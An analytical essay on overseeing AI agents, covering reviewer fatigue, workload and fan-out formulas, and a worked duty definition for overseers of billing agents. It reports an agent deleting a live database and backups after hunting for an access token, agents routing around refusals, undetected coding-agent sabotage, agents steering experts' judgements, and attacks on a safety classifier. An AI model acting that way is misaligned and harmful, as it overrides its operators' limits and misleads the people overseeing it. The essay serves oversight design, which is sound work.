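Refusals can be just as unclear. Another participant refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and tried another approach. The participant couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. Similarly, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, says in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* that an agent without permission to delete a database may look for another way to get the same result. He says that explaining what harm to avoid works much better, though the article gives no figures.

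If the shop's employee refuses a card refund, the agent might issue store credit instead. The definition should have the employee refuse the outcome ("this customer gets no money or credit for this order"), and the software should then block every way of giving either.

### Watching, interrupting and starting again

In the same survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises usage data that show a similar pattern, in which experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. They may be better at noticing trouble, or they may give the agent harder tasks.

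This seems to conflict with the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers rarely watched agents live. But those interviews took place in July and August 2025 and mostly concerned small tasks. People can also interrupt an agent without watching it continuously. Some of the developers relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or too many exchanges with the agent. Software could easily track both and alert the overseer.

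Correcting an agent partway through a run was often disappointing. One developer found that new instructions didn't get the agent back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. An overseer who has to account for the lost work may hesitate to abandon a run, so a stop clause should explicitly allow this. The employer should expect some runs to end this way.

Much of the developers' effort came before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, maintained a file of standing instructions, agreed on a plan with it, and split large tasks into pieces they could test separately. But some used the default settings, and one worked with an agent that another team had configured and had not chosen its model. A definition that makes someone responsible for an agent's limits should also give them access to its settings.

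### Shortcuts in checking finished work

The developers talked most about post hoc review, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that made it manageable. One was to treat passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer said that reading test results was easier than going through the code. Another argued that if the specification and tests fully captured what the product manager or designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code.

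That condition is very hard to meet. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants missed most of the silent defects, which passed the supplied checks. Some developers also had the agent write the tests, so one misunderstanding could affect both the code and the tests. A test for the refund agent might confirm only that no refund exceeds the original payment, in which case it would pass refunds for goods that the customer kept.

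Developers also judged the work by the agent's plan, or skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. Skimming a summary can reveal a missing piece, but it won't show that the agent's account of its own work is wrong. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Comparing agents helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

The fourth shortcut was to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, where overseers are least able to catch its errors. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go. Their approval is weak evidence that the code was sound, even though they did all the reading a review clause might require. The competence clause should let overseers say they can't judge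 an item, and should name someone who can.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to a large volume of work. The developers also put in more effort when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Employers can reasonably allow both if they decide in advance which projects count as serious.

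Repeated corrections add to the workload. When a developer asked an agent to fix one problem, the agent sometimes changed other parts of the code, so the developer had to review everything again. If each review takes ten minutes and the agent needs two rounds of fixes, the three reviews take half an hour. Employers should therefore set workload limits by the number of reviews rather than the number of items.

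### Fieldwork in a biology laboratory

The laboratory that Passi and Singh studied was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks, such as the fruit-fly speed calculation. In another task, the agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, first looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. A fly's legs alternate as it walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong before the labelling starts.

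This check takes seconds and depends on knowing how flies walk, not on reading the agent's trace. But it can miss labels that are all shifted by one frame. Some programming languages number the first video frame 0 and others number it 1, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can introduce this error. The code still runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible, so catching the shift requires a separate check, such as comparing a few labels with the video.

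The refund agent needs both kinds of check. A daily graph of refunds might reveal a sudden jump, but it wouldn't show that the agent had matched each refund to the order above the correct one in a list. The employee would have to open some orders to find that out.

People in the laboratory also argued about how much to tell the agent. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that the maximal prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run. An employer isn't running a test, so it has no reason to hold back useful instructions, but it should count the time people spend writing and updating them.

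These researchers were evaluating agents, so they were looking for faults. Passi and Singh's cases show what careful checking involves, but not how often ordinary users check this carefully or how many errors they catch.

### The dispute over approving each action

Brandwine doubts that people can realistically avoid reflexive approval by paying closer attention. *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026) quotes his view that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions soon do it poorly. Brandwine would use such approval "judiciously, where you absolutely need it". The Next Web groups Google, Microsoft and IBM with Amazon, but the Google executive it quotes was talking about cyber defence, and IBM was calling for human accountability at every stage of AI development.

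AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* explains how a company could move away from constant human approval. At first, a person decides whether each high-consequence operation, such as a payment or a change to valuable data, should go ahead. The company records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened afterwards. If the results are good, the company starts reviewing that type of operation only after it happens, and eventually stops reviewing it. The company can reverse these steps, and some limits stay in place permanently.

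Anthropic similarly leaves routine actions to its classifier and high-stakes production changes to people. Its customers also review finished work. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, left an agent running overnight and had three pull requests to review in the morning. But he checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic picked these customers for publicity, so their examples show that the arrangement works for some teams but not how well it usually works.

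Mitchell and colleagues think overseers fail largely because their jobs make failure likely. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene in time only if they understand the agent's limits, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Builders often provide a way to intervene but not the other things overseers need, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Passi and Singh want builders to let people click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They also want employers to provide time, training and staff, and to give overseers the authority to contest what they find.

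Mitchell and colleagues also draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that as a system handles more of the work, its operators get less practice and are less prepared for the cases it can't handle. An overseer who sees only rare, high-stakes cases could have this problem. This is a serious objection to handing routine work to software and assuming people will stay good at the rest.

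The two sides still agree on a lot. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend letting agents act freely within set bounds, reviewing related actions as a batch, and using automated checks where no judgement is needed. AWS says reviewers need to see the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences. It also warns that too many approvals shift liability to people "placed in a position to fail", which is close to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. Neither side defends a prompt for every action, but they differ over how much support people need once most prompts are gone.

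### Whether time, information or authority is missing

Claude Code users can refuse any action they are asked about, and they readily reject plans, so a lack of authority doesn't explain most routine approvals. Authority matters more in other parts of the job, such as changing an agent's settings or postponing a deadline.

The evidence that overseers lack time is better, though it is self-reported. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Nobody has yet shown that giving overseers more time would make them catch more errors.

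More information doesn't reliably help overseers. Almost 58% of the same respondents wanted lasting records of what agents had done, but people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study caught no more errors when they had a clearer trace. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools won't be enough. Information is more likely to help if the duty definition specifies what the overseer must do with it.

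Yan's participants blocked no more overreaches when they had fewer prompts to answer, so removing prompts isn't enough either. Moving people to reviewing finished work also gives them more of it to check. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at organisations produce about 25% more pull requests, but it has not published how many defects those users catch in review.

AWS's method of earning autonomy has a related weakness. If an overseer approves nearly everything by reflex, the records will show close agreement between the person and the agent, whether or not the agent is reliable. The company should therefore give much more weight to what happened afterwards than to agreement, and use seeded checks to find out whether the overseer was paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers who train agents on such approvals may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim,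 though they have not observed this.

Software checks need testing too. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's classifier with synthetic examples, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. AWS wants fixed rules to make the final decision about risk, because malicious text could cause an AI model to label a dangerous request as safe. A refund cap is easy to write as a fixed rule, but it's harder to write one for whether a customer's story makes sense. A model could therefore flag doubtful cases for the employee, but it shouldn't be able to raise the cap.

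On balance, the evidence favours automating routine approvals. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, and neither side has shown that people can carefully approve hundreds of actions a day. High-stakes changes still deserve a person's attention. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how a human reviewer refused a harmful change that an AI agent proposed during a 2026 test.

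Mitchell and colleagues have the better argument about the work that remains. Brandwine says that whoever deploys an agent stays responsible for an outage it causes, even if they didn't approve each step. This is fair to a manager who chose the agent and its permissions, but much less fair to an employee who had to use the agent and couldn't change its permissions. The shop's definition should name the person who sets the limits and hold that person responsible for them.

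The shop could let its software pay small refunds to the original card and send all other refunds to the employee. This would free some of the employee's time, which the shop should use for opening order records, checking samples of the small refunds and handling some claims without the agent. If the shop cuts the employee's hours instead, the employee will have fewer prompts to answer but no more time to check each one.

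## Calculating how much one overseer can handle

If software pays the small refunds, the shop still has to decide how many larger refunds one employee can check. Three calculations can help by estimating how busy the employee will be, how many agents one person can keep up with, and how much worse the checking gets as items add up.

### Workload and waiting time

The simplest calculation gives the share of the employee's time that the checks will take:

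- workload = requests per hour × minutes per check ÷ minutes available per hour

If 24 requests arrive each hour and each takes two minutes to check, the employee needs 48 of the 60 minutes, a workload of 80%. Above 100%, the queue keeps growing until fewer requests arrive.

Queues also form well below 100%, because requests don't arrive evenly. Suppose five extra requests arrive at once, adding ten minutes of work. At 80% the employee has 12 spare minutes an hour and clears the backlog in 50 minutes. At 95% the employee has only three spare minutes an hour, so clearing the backlog takes more than three hours, and another burst may well come before then.

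Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory to calculate the average wait. For one reviewer and requests that arrive at random, it is:

- average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × minutes per check

Here ρ is the workload as a fraction, and c is the standard deviation of the checking times divided by their average, which shows how much the checks vary in length. The last two columns below assume an average of two minutes per check. In the first of these, every check takes two minutes. In the second, nine out of ten checks take one minute and the tenth takes 11.

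| Requests an hour | Workload | Average wait, equal checks | Average wait, mixed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| 21 | 70% | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 4 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 9 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 29 minutes | 94 minutes |

These are long-run averages, and a shift that starts with an empty queue might end before waits get as long as those in the bottom row. The employee is equally busy in both cases, but customers wait more than three times as long with the mixed checks, because one long check delays every request behind it. An employer should record both the average checking time and how much it varies. The shop could also send complicated refunds to a different person.

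A long queue gives the reviewer a reason to hurry. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, every minute spent on one item delays all the others, so a reviewer who wants to keep total losses down responds to a longer queue by letting more low- and medium-risk items through unchecked and spending less time on the rest. This is a mathematical result about a rational reviewer, and the paper doesn't test it on people. But it fits the records from Mozilla, where reviewers with longer queues missed more bugs.

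Hurrying can even add to the work. Suppose an employee spends two minutes checking each request, and 2% come back as complaints that take 20 minutes each. The average request then takes 2.4 minutes. If the employee cuts the check to one minute and 8% come back, the average rises to 2.6 minutes. At 24 requests an hour, that raises the workload from 96% to 104% of the employee's time.

Bartolucci and Vivo also conclude that an agent relieves an overloaded team only if checking its work and correcting the errors that slip through take less time than doing the work by hand. This holds however fast the agent produces a first version.

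The employer then has to choose a maximum. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. For the shop, 70% means 21 requests an hour. That limit is a reasonable place to start, though research on vehicle operators can't show that it is right for refunds.

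The definition also has to cover what happens when an overseer reaches the limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum review load for each reviewer, risk level and time period. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling agents, ties the permitted wait for review to how long someone can still undo the action. If a bank can recall a payment for 30 minutes, an average wait of 29 minutes is far too long, since many requests will wait longer than the average. Under *SARC*, the system refuses the action by default when the wait exceeds its limit.

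The checking time is the weakest part of the workload calculation. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 10.8 minutes when they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed one. At a 70% workload, the longer time would allow fewer than four items an hour and the shorter time about seven. The right time for checking alone is somewhere between the two.

A low workload also doesn't show that the checks are any good. An employee who approves each of 24 requests in five seconds has a workload of about 3%.

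### The number of agents one person can oversee

The workload calculation suits a queue of separate requests. For someone who looks after several agents at once, researchers in robotics have a different estimate, called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), define it using two times. The first is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The second is how much attention it then needs:

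- fan-out = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

If an agent can run for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one overseer can handle 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. While the first agent runs, the overseer has time to give the four others five minutes each before the first needs attention again.

Each agent takes up five of every 25 minutes, or 20% of the overseer's time, so five agents leave the overseer no spare time. Keeping the overseer's workload below 70% would allow only three agents.

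Attention time also grows with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, working out what that robot is doing, planning what it should do next, and giving it the instruction. Choosing a robot and getting back into the details of what it is doing both take longer when there are more robots. Olsen and Goodrich think the second delay probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. If switching among five agents raises attention time from five minutes to seven, fan-out falls from 5 to 3.9.

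Cummings and Mitchell add the time a vehicle spends waiting for help:

- fan-out = unattended time ÷ (attention time + waiting time) + 1

Adding five minutes of waiting lowers the number of agents in the example from five to three. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated drones to find out how much people's delays matter. Including the waits lowered the estimated number of drones one person could handle by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

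Most of the waiting happened because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone. Even when the software armed and fired the drones' weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, the estimate fell by 36%. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the finding matters for AI agents, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on without any sign that it needs help.

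Tests with simulated robots also show how much the number one person can handle depends on the job. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), had groups of eight people race to search mazes with up to 18 robots each. With the most capable robots, people kept an average of 5.1 active in mazes with many obstacles and 9.1 in mazes with fewer. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut the average from 2.5 to 0.9, because they reached the next obstacle sooner. Faster AI agents could similarly reach their next decisions sooner, reducing the number one person can oversee.

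Olsen and Wood first measured unattended time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, and the results were consistently too high. In practice, people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, or gave it shorter goals because they didn't trust it. An employer should therefore measure how often its overseers actually step in rather than how long the agent can run before it stops.

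#### What developers with several agents do

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who were experienced at running several coding agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. One person gave small, separate jobs to as many as 20. Here too, agents often waited unnoticed, and people would return to a session to find that the agent had stopped to ask a question. One person couldn't remember what they had told an agent by the time they got back to it.

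The researchers then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a summary of each session, and flashes when an agent needs an answer. Sixteen developers each spent 20 minutes on one project with the tool and 20 minutes on another without it. With the tool, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers completed 63% more tasks per minute. They did not feel significantly more in control or significantly more successful at redirecting the agents.

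This is good evidence that a tool can help people keep more agents busy, at least in short sessions. The researchers left code review out of the tasks, so the result isn't evidence that people can check more work. With the tool, participants completed about 27 tasks an hour. A reviewer with no other work would have just over two minutes to check each one.

Even one agent can write faster than a person can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that coding agents write 34 to 47 tokens (pieces of words) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. If an agent wrote continuously for 20 minutes at the slower rate, someone with five minutes could read about 4% of the output. A fan-out of five therefore works only if the overseer can safely skip nearly everything. Whether they can depends on which parts the duty definition requires them to read. The formula also has no term for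 the errors they miss.

### Fatigue and the number of escalations

The first two calculations treat an overseer's fiftieth check as if it were as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops this assumption. In Turan's model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity C, after which reliability falls by 0.02 with each further item until it reaches a floor of 0.2:

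- reliability at item n = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never more than 1 or less than 0.2

With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to item 25, half of them at item 50, and a fifth from item 65 onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan had labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning a person should approve or block them. Software gave each action a risk score and escalated those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. With C = 25, escalating every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while escalating only the riskiest 64% of actions let through 42% of the dangerous ones.

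The difference comes from reviewer fatigue. When the software escalates all 125 actions, the reviewer handles the last 60 at the lowest reliability, and average reliability is about 48%. When it escalates 80, the reviewer handles only the last 15 at the lowest reliability, and the average is about 65%. The other 45 actions go ahead without review, and at least three of them must be dangerous, since 83 were dangerous and the reviewer saw only 80. But the software had given these 45 the lowest scores, so skipping them did less harm than tiring the reviewer would have.

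Skipping actions at random would have helped much less. The best share to escalate also depends on the reviewer's capacity. With C = 50, escalating 72% of actions worked best and let through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% when the software escalated everything.

Someone who wants a harmful action approved could also take advantage of a high volume of requests.

Turan acknowledges that nobody measured the fatigue curve, which is the model's main weakness. The slope, the floor and the capacities are all assumptions, and escalating everything does worse largely because the model assumes that reviewers tire this way. The model also has no term for rest, although breaks restored performance in the experiments on long watches.

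The labels are uncertain too. Turan had an AI model label the same actions while playing three different reviewers, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, while the pragmatic one called 87 safe. The share of dangerous actions that get through therefore depends partly on whose definition of danger is used. By Turan's labels, two-thirds of these actions were dangerous, which is probably a far higher share than most overseers see.

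### Where the fatigue model and the measurements disagree

Anthropic's experiment is a rough test of Turan's model. The reviewer in the model starts at 100%, but Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their checking got worse, as in the model, but they let most dangerous commands through even early in a session, when fatigue could not explain it.

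A workload cap would therefore have helped only a little. If it had kept everyone at the early rate, people would have stopped 170 of every 1,000 dangerous commands instead of 136.

Adjusting Turan's model gives a similar answer. Suppose the reviewer's reliability at every point is only 17% of what Turan assumes. Escalating everything would then let through about 93% of dangerous actions, and escalating 64% would let through about 90%. Escalating less is still better, but the gain shrinks from 15 percentage points to under three.

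A dedicated reviewer might start much higher than Anthropic's testers did. But Long and colleagues cite another study in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even with an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common reason was that they had barely reviewed it.

A cap is more valuable when people check well at the start. Suppose clear instructions and required evidence raise the early detection rate to 60%, and it then falls in the same proportion as in Anthropic's experiment. After 50 prompts it would be about 18%, so stopping earlier could prevent a drop of up to 42 percentage points. The employer should therefore improve the check before putting much effort into fine-tuning the cap.

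An employer can also replace Turan's assumed curve with one of its own by placing seeded checks at random points in each shift and comparing the early results with the late ones. It takes about 100 checks in each group to reliably tell a 60% detection rate from a 40% one. With five early and five late checks a day, one overseer would reach that number in 20 working days. Until the results are in, any cap is a guess, and it should be low if the agent's mistakes are hard to undo.

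## A duty definition written out for one deployment

Employers have begun to advertise jobs overseeing AI agents, but the advertisements list many duties and few limits. 1NCE's *AI Support Operations Supervisor (all)* describes a supervisor for an automated system that answers customers' first support requests. The supervisor monitors dashboards and logs, handles incidents, takes on cases the system can't resolve, reviews its answers, suggests improvements and reports on performance. The advertisement doesn't rank these duties, limit the workload, rule out any other tasks or give the supervisor authority to halt the system. It does require "rapid recovery" after incidents and a service that meets its agreed standards, which gives the supervisor a reason to leave an agent running despite doubts about it.

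Bretton AI's *AI Operations Specialist* role is similar. The company's agents investigate suspected money laundering for banks, and the specialist reviews their work, tests new features, analyses case data and supports the largest customers. New graduates can apply, and experience in financial services is only a bonus. New hires do shadow experienced colleagues in their first month, which is sensible. Both companies may have fuller instructions that they don't publish.

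*To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers* (Srinivasan and Wei, 2026) proposes a more senior role, closer to that of an overseer's manager. According to PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*, agent managers would set performance measures, monitor outputs, audit decisions and oversee retraining.

Government guidance goes a little further. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* recommends naming a person accountable for each agent, with a delegate for absences, and planning how much oversight the agent will need, who will provide it and how to deal with fatigue. The Australian Government's *Whole of AI lifecycle*, part of a technical standard, requires agencies to assign human accountability and maintain oversight. Neither specifies how many cases an overseer should handle or how long a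 watch should last. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what the frameworks require.

### An invented billing department

Suppose a telephone company has six AI agents that correct customers' billing records in a live database. An agent reads a complaint, finds the error, such as a missed discount, and changes the record. An automated check lets routine corrections through and escalates the rest, which come to 240 a day. Reviewing an escalation properly takes four minutes on average.

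Three overseers are usually on duty at once. Each overseer's post covers two agents and receives about eight escalations an hour. Bills go out at 8 p.m., and staff can easily reverse a correction before then. A billing manager, who has a named deputy, sets the agents' permissions and is responsible for them.

The full definition follows, with the evidence for each clause. The label "judgement" marks clauses that rest mainly on judgement.

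### Approving corrections

> Clause 1 (primary duty). While on duty, the overseer must give first priority to stopping a faulty agent and second priority to deciding escalations. The overseer may do other work only when neither is needed.

Air traffic rules and the record-keeping in the Lexington and Washington accidents give this moderate support.

> Clause 2 (evidence). Before approving a correction, the overseer must open the contract and the payment record and enter what the customer owed and what the customer paid. The overseer must refuse the correction if the agent's new balance doesn't match these figures. The overseer may also refuse a correction that matches but looks wrong.

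Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with silent defects supports this fairly well. The clause concerns the exact balance because someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out.

> Clause 3 (summaries). The overseer must not approve a correction from the agent's summary alone, and must enter both figures before opening the summary.

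In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. This is good evidence that an agent can steer experts, though the analysts weren't necessarily wrong, because such choices often have more than one reasonable answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether entering the figures first reduces the agent's influence.

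> Clause 4 (commissioned work; judgement). The overseer must not approve work that they asked an agent to do. Another overseer must decide whether to approve it, from an account that no agent can use.

GitHub's rule for Copilot and the EU's trading rules separate roles similarly. The agents at Bashi AI showed why the account matters. No study has measured how many errors this separation alone prevents.

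### Stopping the agents

> Clause 5 (when to stop). The overseer must stop an agent at once, without asking anyone, if it uses a login or opens a table that is not on its list, gives a customer the same credit twice, or tries another route to a correction that someone has refused. If two agents show the same sign within an hour, the overseer must stop all six. The overseer may stop any agent for other reasons. The overseer must stop the agent before investigating, and only the billing manager or deputy may restart it.

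The Washington controller asked a question when the rules called for a safety alert, which is some support for stopping first. The list of signs rests on judgement. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the incident behind the first sign. In April 2026, a coding agent at the car rental platform PocketOS ran into a credential problem in a test environment. It searched an unrelated file for an access token and deleted the company's live database and its backups. The founder was still restoring the service 30 hours later.

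A person might not have reacted in time. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself before calling a person. The database should therefore cut off any agent that uses an unlisted login. The overseer's stop control should be outside the agents, as the Government of Canada recommends. It should also cancel unfinished corrections so that no record stays half changed.

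> Clause 6 (good faith; judgement). The company must not penalise anyone who stops an agent in good faith, even if nothing was wrong. It may use needless stops to improve the list of signs.

According to *The Law of Stop*, existing legal duties don't specify what should happen when someone stops a system wrongly. When problems are rare, most stops will be false alarms. An overseer who expects blame for false alarms will probably wait for more evidence before stopping the system, but no experiment has tested this clause.

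### Workload, posts and breaks

> Clause 7 (secondary tasks). While an escalation is open, the overseer must not do any other work. Between escalations, the overseer may answer email or read customer complaints. While on duty, the overseer must not take calls, attend meetings or write reports.

Eight escalations an hour leave 28 minutes free, in gaps of about three and a half minutes, so the permitted tasks have to be easy to drop. Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment gives moderate support for the ban on other work, but the choice of permitted tasks is a matter of judgement.

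> Clause 8 (workload limit). The software must not send an overseer more than ten escalations in an hour. At the limit, both agents on that post must pause until the next hour. The overseer must not shorten checks or stay late to catch up. Any escalation still undecided at 8 p.m. counts as refused, and the company must hold that customer's bill.

Ten checks take 40 minutes, or 67% of the hour, just under the 70% workload above which vehicle operators did worse. The code review records also support a limit, but the exact number is a judgement. The ban on staying late is based on the workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, where participants felt so responsible for errors that they were willing to finish checking in their free time. AWS recommends timeouts so that an absent reviewer doesn't block work indefinitely, and in this deployment a correction that times out is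 always refused.

> Clause 9 (combining posts). One overseer may cover two posts only if the agents on those posts sent a total of ten escalations or fewer in the past hour. The software must log the change and the overseer's reason. If the count rises above ten, the agents on one post must pause.

Two posts normally send about 16 escalations an hour, so this is possible only at quiet times. The Washington investigation gives limited support for having a threshold, and the number itself is again a judgement.

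> Clause 10 (breaks and handover). The overseer must leave the screen for at least ten minutes after each hour on duty. The next overseer must read the list of open cases and stopped agents, ask about anything odd, and then say that they have taken over. Until then, the first overseer stays on duty. If nobody can take over, both agents must pause.

Experiments on long watches provide good evidence for breaks. They suggest a limit of about 30 minutes for live watching. These agents wait for an answer, so an hour seems reasonable, though that figure is a judgement. The handover follows air traffic practice, which is weaker support than the experiments.

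### Skill and seeded checks

> Clause 11 (subject skill). Before starting, the overseer must judge 20 past corrections, some of them wrong, and explain each decision well enough to pass. After that, the overseer must correct accounts by hand for 40 minutes a day. The overseer may send any case they can't judge to a named billing specialist.

The controlled tests give moderate support for requiring skill, but skill can't replace clause 3, because the analysts who followed Anthropic's agent were professionals. The 40-minute figure is a judgement. The Government of Canada suggests having experts occasionally do an agent's tasks by hand and comparing the results, which the company could do in these practice sessions.

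> Clause 12 (seeded checks). The company must plant ten false corrections a day among the escalations, at random times and covering every known kind of error. It must keep them out of the live records and tell overseers the same day what they missed. It must not use the results to set pay or discipline anyone.

Good evidence supports using seeded checks to measure detection, but the evidence that they improve it is weaker. In 20 working days the company gets 200 results, but only about 40 for each of the five overseers. An overseer who catches 24 out of 40 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 45% to 75%, a range too wide to use in an appraisal.

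### The number of people needed

At four minutes each, 240 escalations take 960 minutes, or 16 hours of review a day.

An eight-hour shift includes six hours on duty. The other two hours go to breaks (50 minutes), handovers (30 minutes) and practice (40 minutes). The company plans for nine checks an hour, one below the limit, so each person does 36 minutes of review an hour, or 3.6 hours a shift. Dividing the 16 hours of review by 3.6 gives 4.4, so the company needs five people.

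Four people working at the limit could just manage 240 escalations, but only if the work arrived perfectly evenly. The ten seeded checks add 40 minutes a day, which five people can absorb. If a proper check takes five minutes instead of four, the company needs six people and a lower hourly limit. If each person is away one day in eight, the company needs about six on the payroll to have five at work each day.

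### Halving the escalations

The company could instead let the automated check decide half of the escalations, presumably the easy ones. If those take two minutes each and the other 120 take six, the overseers still have 12 hours of review and the company needs four people, which saves only one job. If the remaining escalations took four minutes each, they would take eight hours and need three people.

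The automated check would now decide 120 corrections a day that people used to see. Suppose 2% of these are wrong, which is 48 in 20 working days:

| Who decides | Assumed share of wrong corrections caught | Wrong corrections that get through in 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers | 60% | 19 |
| A strong automated check | 89% | 5 |
| A weak automated check | 30% | 34 |

The 89% is the rate at which Claude Code's classifier blocked dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The company shouldn't expect the same rate here, because those commands were clearly dangerous, while a wrong credit can look exactly like a right one. The corrections here are also the ones that the check escalated because it couldn't settle them.

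A faulty rule in the check could also repeat one mistake across hundreds of accounts before anybody noticed, while different overseers are less likely to all miss the same thing. Changing the check can make it miss things it used to catch. When Anthropic strengthened its classifier, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

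The company should first have the check record a decision on every escalation for a month while people still make the actual decisions. It could then let the check decide the kinds of correction on which it does at least as well as the overseers, retest it after every update, and have someone review a daily sample before the bills go out.

### One difficult hour

One afternoon, an overseer is covering two agents when a colleague goes home ill. A faulty price change has doubled the rate of escalations, and the billing manager wants a report by 3 p.m.

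| Time | What happens | Clause | What the definition requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The colleague's post is empty | 9, 10 | The overseer doesn't take it, because the two posts sent 16 escalations in the past hour. The colleague's agents pause. |
| 2:05 | The manager asks for the report | 1, 7 | The overseer replies between escalations that it must wait until they are off duty. |
| 2:10 | Every summary blames the same price change | 2, 3 | The overseer still enters both figures for each customer. |
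| 2:20 | A correction belongs to a batch the overseer ordered that morning | 4 | Another overseer decides it. |
| 2:25 | A customer has an unfamiliar business contract | 11 | The overseer sends the case to the specialist. |
| 2:34 | The tenth escalation arrives | 8 | The overseer checks it at normal speed. Both agents pause until 3:00. |
| 2:45 | In the complaints, the overseer sees that two agents have each given a customer the same credit twice | 5 | The overseer stops all six agents, then tells the manager. |
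| 3:00 | The hour ends | 10 | The overseer takes a ten-minute break. |
| 3:30 | The manager finds that both customers were owed two identical credits | 6 | The manager restarts the agents and does not penalise the overseer. |
| 6:00 | The shift ends | 12 | The overseer learns which escalations were planted and whether they missed any. |

At this rate, six agents would send 48 escalations an hour, but the two remaining overseers may take only 20 between them, so some customers will wait until the evening or the next day. The manager can shorten the delay by calling in another overseer or fixing the price change. If the manager insists on the report by 3 p.m., someone has to relieve the overseer first, or that post's agents must pause. The manager then has to choose openly between the report and the corrections, instead of leaving the overseer to attempt both.

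### Box-ticking and cost

Detailed duties may invite box-ticking, and twelve clauses are a lot to remember. An overseer could stop looking for anything the form doesn't mention, or enter two figures without thinking about them, although figures are at least harder to fake than a tick.

Seeded checks can show whether the form helps. For a month, the software could prompt for the figures on a random half of the escalations and let the overseer check the rest in any way. The company would then have about 100 planted corrections in each half, enough for a rough comparison. Some of them should contain errors that the two figures don't reveal, such as a credit to the wrong customer's account. If the figures make no difference, the company should change or drop clause 2.

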